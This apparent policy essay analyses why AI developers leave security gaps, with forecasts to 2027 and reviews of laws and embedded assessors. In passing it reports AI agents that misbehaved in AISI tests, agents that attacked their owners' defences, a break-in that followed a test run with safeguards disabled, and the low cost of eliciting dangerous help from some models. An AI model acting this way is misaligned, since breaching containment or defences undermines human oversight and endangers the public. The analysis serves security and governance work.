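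### Release dates and written standards

The historical evidence that schedule pressure causes systems to ship with known security gaps is mixed. An Army official described a rush in 2025, and in surveys many software developers blame deadlines, but GAO's 2018 audit describes no weakness that was clearly left open to meet a deadline.

At an AI company, the deadline is usually the next model release. If the company isn't ready to meet a security standard its policy requires, it can delay the release, openly miss the standard, or rewrite it. Rewriting is the easiest option, so companies under schedule pressure are likely to narrow their standards shortly before launches.

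Anthropic narrowed its standard eight days before activating it in May 2025. That case suggested the prediction, so it can't also be used to test it. A test would also have to rule out coincidence. If a company releases four major models a year, the 30 days before each release cover about a third of the year, so about a third of randomly timed policy changes would fall just before a launch. Three randomly timed changes in a row would all do so only about 4% of the time.

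Companies may also weaken a commitment when no particular launch is at stake. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3 of its policy. Anthropic attributed the change to competition in general.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a useful comparison because it has no product to sell. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its own agents misbehaved during a test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. The institute, too, made these changes only after an incident, so commercial deadlines can't be the only reason organisations act late.

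### Old access paths

The cases of trains, drones and police radios are strong evidence that security gaps take longer to fix when a lot of equipment is already in use. AI companies have newer equipment, but they are quickly adding data centres, cloud partners and internal tools. A company that introduces a stricter login has to update every program that used the old one, and may keep the old one working in the meantime.

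Backward compatibility predicts that new controls will leave exceptions for older systems. The chance of at least one exception rises with the number of sites. If each of 20 sites independently has a 95% chance of being fully covered, there is about a 36% chance that all 20 are.

AI companies have an advantage over railways because one company often controls both ends of a connection and can order the change. The prediction would look wrong if outside assessors with full access found that a developer had retired its old access paths everywhere within a few months of adopting a new control.

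### Cost and who bears the harm

The evidence that cost delays security fixes is moderate, because one missile-defence site had to wait for funding while others fixed their gaps for almost nothing. For AI developers, the biggest drawback of tighter security may be slower research. They will therefore probably adopt controls that barely affect researchers, such as requiring two people to approve access to model weights, long before they move most research onto isolated networks.

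Companies also have less reason to invest in security when outsiders bear the harm, and the shift in liability for card fraud is the best evidence that this matters. An AI developer loses money if a rival copies its secrets, but the public bears most of the harm if a terrorist misuses its model. This predicts that developers will guard better against theft by rivals than against harm to the public.

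The evidence so far is mixed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes tests of how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model's reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. That help cost under $300 each from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. All four developers can impose losses on outsiders, yet two still built strong safeguards. Anthropic also designed ASL-3 around weapons that mainly threaten the public, but the standard doesn't cover threats from some insiders at its cloud partners, which are also its rivals.

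### Wrong assumptions and shared duties

The Predator and the water utilities' controllers are good historical evidence of mistaken beliefs. Leading AI developers are less likely to overlook foreign spies, whom Anthropic names in its reports. In 2026, the developers' mistakes more often concerned their own models and controls.

Gioino quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI as saying that models inside AI companies often run without internal safeguards. Chan did not link this to a specific incident, but OpenAI has said that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The next serious failure is therefore likely to begin somewhere the company considers low-risk, such as a test environment or a contractor's platform. This prediction covers only failures that become public, since a foreign intelligence service may steal weights without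 anyone noticing.

Divided responsibility is the explanation best supported by the AI cases of 2026, and the evidence from weapons contracts and railways also supports it well. If it is right, failures will cluster where two organisations or teams each rely on the other. A run of serious incidents inside single teams with clear duties would count against it.

### The predictions and their confidence

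The predictions below run to the end of 2027. "Leading developers" means Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The percentages are judgements, and they are highest for predictions that only require current practice to continue.

| Cause | Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule pressure | A leading developer narrows a published security commitment in the 30 days before a major release | 60% | Developers delay releases to finish controls, without an incident to prompt them |
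| Backward compatibility | An incident report or outside assessment describes an old access path that a newer control missed | 80% | Assessors with full access find no such paths |
| Cost of the repair | No leading developer moves most of its research onto isolated networks | 85% | One does so without a legal requirement |
| Externality | With equal budgets, testers find it harder to steal a developer's secrets than to get dangerous help from its models | 55% | The two are equally hard, or theft is easier |
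| Mistaken beliefs | The next serious disclosed failure begins in a system its owner considered low-risk | 70% | It begins in the main product or where the company stores its weights |
| Divided responsibility | At least half of serious disclosed failures involve a partner, or teams that relied on each other | 75% | Most occur within one team that had a clear duty |

### Where AI developers have an advantage

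A developer can update a hosted model for every customer at once, whereas the Air Force had to fit new radios to its drones. Many known gaps can therefore be fixed sooner. *Sell First, Fix Later* implies that this ability also makes early release more attractive. Updating a hosted model doesn't help with models whose weights are already public.

Some employees of AI companies press hard for security and safety, but their influence has limits, as Andrew Harris found at Microsoft. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes one who believed the reason was "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". OpenAI told the Associated Press that the firings were not about safety concerns. Whoever is right, the dispute may make other employees more cautious about raising problems.

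AI companies can also use their own models to find and fix flaws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period when AI may give defenders a meaningful advantage. OpenAI sells the tools it recommends. The scanner records also show that many organisations already know about more flaws than they can repair. AI developers are better placed than most because their agents can write repairs too, but people still have to decide how much to test each repair before deploying it.

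### Where their position is worse

A developer can't take back stolen weights, but the weights lose value over time. A model stolen in 2024 would be of little use to a rival in 2026, while a stolen submarine design could stay useful for decades. The worrying exception is a model that can do AI research by itself, because a thief could use it to build better models.

AI capability also grows faster than capability in weapons programmes. Generous, Cook and Pruet write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. They argue that defence planning relied on defences being built in step with scientific progress, and that AI will break this link. An AI company can improve its defences much faster than a weapons laboratory can, but the model it protects may become far more valuable before the work is finished.

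Attackers have AI as well. OpenAI acknowledges that the abilities it wants to give defenders can also help criminals steal passwords and exploit flaws.

None of the older systems could attack its owner's defences by itself. AI agents did this in 2026, so developers have to contain their models as well as protect them from theft. The history of trains and payment cards offers little guidance on containment.

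### Two warnings from 2024

In a February 2024 talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. He thought ordinary incentives might get them to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but were very unlikely to get them to SL5.

Ladish mainly argued that a company that paid to reach SL5 would fall behind rivals that didn't. He cited RAND's suggestion that the necessary research might take five years, and guessed that reaching SL5 would cost about a third of a company's budget. He also pointed out that strong incentives may not be enough. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property in the F-35 fighter, yet China stole many of the designs, partly by breaking into less secure suppliers first.

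Nearly three years later, security reviews reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which fits his forecast well. The companies may have improved more than this suggests, because staying at the same level requires keeping up with attackers, who have also improved. RAND's five years don't end until 2029, and the guess about budgets is hard to check because developers don't publish what SL5 would cost them.

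Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher who had warned OpenAI's board, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that AI companies could barely stop amateur hackers, a harsher assessment than Ladish's. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, by June 2026 at the latest.

It is very hard to say whether they did, because copying an idea doesn't remove the original and Aschenbrenner did not specify which breakthroughs would count. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. Strong Chinese models such as GLM 5.3 suggest a smaller lead, but that could be due to theft, independent research or methods that other companies had published. Ladish expected that states had already stolen weights, which is also hard to check because, as he noted, most state attacks are never detected.

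Aschenbrenner's point about preparation time has held up better. He argued that protection against states takes years to build, so companies should start a crash programme immediately if AI might match human researchers by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic expects that its models might automate research as soon as early 2027, but it began its project on extreme security in spring 2026, less than a year earlier.

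He also answered the objection that strict security would slow research. Even if it slowed each company by 10%, he argued, working at 90% of full speed and keeping the lead would be better than working at full speed while a rival steals everything.

That comparison assumes theft is otherwise certain. Let p be the chance of theft without the strict measures and q the chance with them. If theft destroys the whole benefit of the research, the measures are worthwhile when

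0.9(1 − q) > 1 − p

If p, the chance of theft without the security measures, is 50%, a 10% slowdown is worthwhile only if the measures reduce that chance to below about 44%, which seems achievable. If p is only 5%, even perfect security is not worth the same slowdown. The formula leaves out the harm that a thief could do to the public, so the full case for security is stronger. An individual company may still refuse the measures because slowing down would let its rivals move ahead.

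Aschenbrenner expected the US government to demand much tighter security eventually, perhaps very late. By late 2026 the government had become more involved, partly through a White House framework for testing how well advanced models can hack computers, described in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such tests measure how dangerous a model is, which helps in deciding how much protection it needs, but they don't measure how well its owner protects it.

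### State laws and the European code

California's disclosure law, SB 53, protects whistleblowers and requires reports of serious safety incidents within 15 days, but it sets no minimum standard for protecting model weights. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

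A first violation in New York can bring a fine of up to $1 million. A company at the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine alone gives it little reason to delay a release. Publicity may matter more, because customers and reporters can compare a company's published promises with what it did. But this also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

Illinois goes further by requiring yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

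The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced models, and the Safety and Security Chapter of its Code of Practice offers one way to meet them, as *AI Act Documents* explains. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company following the Code might write. In this draft, the company identifies each serious risk and continues only if it decides the risk is acceptable. This resembles NIST's procedure for risk acceptance.

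METR's example requires SL3 protection before the company develops models with certain dangerous abilities, including automating damaging cyberattacks. A developer just below SL3 that adopted this rule would have to improve its security before developing such models. But METR chose these requirements itself, and the Code doesn't prescribe them. The example also exempts a model from weight protection if anyone can already download a more capable one, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

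### Bills before Congress and liability

None of the three major frontier AI bills before Congress had become law by December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

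Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, well after the point when Anthropic thinks its models might be able to automate AI research. The bill will also need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and the new Senate has 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

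Recent incidents have influenced the proposals. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, a congressman sought to add rules on containing models to the act. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that some senators have also discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

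Two narrower bills deal directly with theft. One, from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would require the Pentagon's AI contractors to report security breaches such as stolen weights within three days, according to Defense One (2026). The other would direct the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign theft and sabotage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. Neither would require developers to reach a particular security level, though fast reporting could warn others that a dangerous model had been stolen.

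Liability would address the externality more directly. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. Most American shops converted to chip cards within about three years of the change in liability for card fraud, but that case was much easier. Card fraud happens constantly, so a shop could estimate its losses, and banks could usually identify which shop had accepted a counterfeit card.

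Theft of model weights would be rare and might stay secret. Someone harmed in an attack might be unable to show that the attacker used the stolen model, and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make the developer take all of that damage into account. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, covers actions a model takes against the developer's intentions, so it may not cover a thief who deliberately uses stolen weights for an attack.

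### Weapons testing as a model for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI (2026)*, released in November, proposes treating AI more like nuclear material, dangerous pathogens and weapons. The paper is unsigned but reads like the work of a politician's office. Law360 reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee unveiled a framework for catastrophic AI risks, which may be the same document.

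The framework has three main parts:

- Federal agencies would publish a common scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level.
- Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse.
- AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to pass documented risk assessments and independent tests. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings could be liable for the harm.

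The paper presents weapons buying as the standard to copy, stating that a new weapon must pass strict procurement standards, safety reviews and independent testing before it reaches the field. The auditors' findings show that this describes weapons' cybersecurity poorly. Testers found serious weaknesses in nearly every major programme, and some programmes left known weaknesses unfixed. The Pentagon has since cut most of its test office's civilian posts.

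The paper also praises the Pentagon for stationing its own staff in contractors' factories. These inspectors mostly check work against the contract, and some of the contracts GAO examined originally had no cybersecurity requirements. An inspector checking work against one of those contracts would have had no security standard to enforce.

The proposed hazard scale could prevent that problem by setting requirements before examiners arrive. The record also supports putting outsiders inside an organisation, since staff at the missile-defence sites closed some gaps while the auditors were there. But the framework would work only if someone were required to act on the results, because officials in weapons programmes had plenty of test reports and could still leave the weaknesses open.

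Punishing companies for hiding risks they know about could lead them to avoid looking for risks, as some weapons programmes once did. Examiners with full access would reduce this danger because they could look for themselves.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given some outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions.

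In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

A related paper listed among the publications of GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* finds that embedded assessors can study risks that depend on a company's internal systems. Several of the 2026 failures involved such risks. An assessor who could read internal messages might have connected the warnings that different OpenAI teams saw before the Hugging Face break-in.

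The comparison with bank examiners is generous to METR, because examiners work for a government and have legal powers. METR's staff are inside Anthropic because the company allows it, and they can't stop a release. They are also better known for studying how models behave than for breaking into networks, so their presence is weak evidence about whether a foreign state could steal the weights.

Assessors also need employees who will talk to them. Tomek Korbak, one of three researchers OpenAI dismissed, told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. If other employees conclude that talking to an assessor is risky, the assessor will learn less, even when working in the company's offices.

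The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. That deadline may be too early. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on a proposed federal framework, warns that there is not yet a supply of certified assessors and that some of the necessary test methods do not exist. Companies that have to hire an auditor within weeks, with no agreed standard for the work, could easily choose the one who asks the fewest questions, as Anderson found software vendors did when they paid for their own evaluations.
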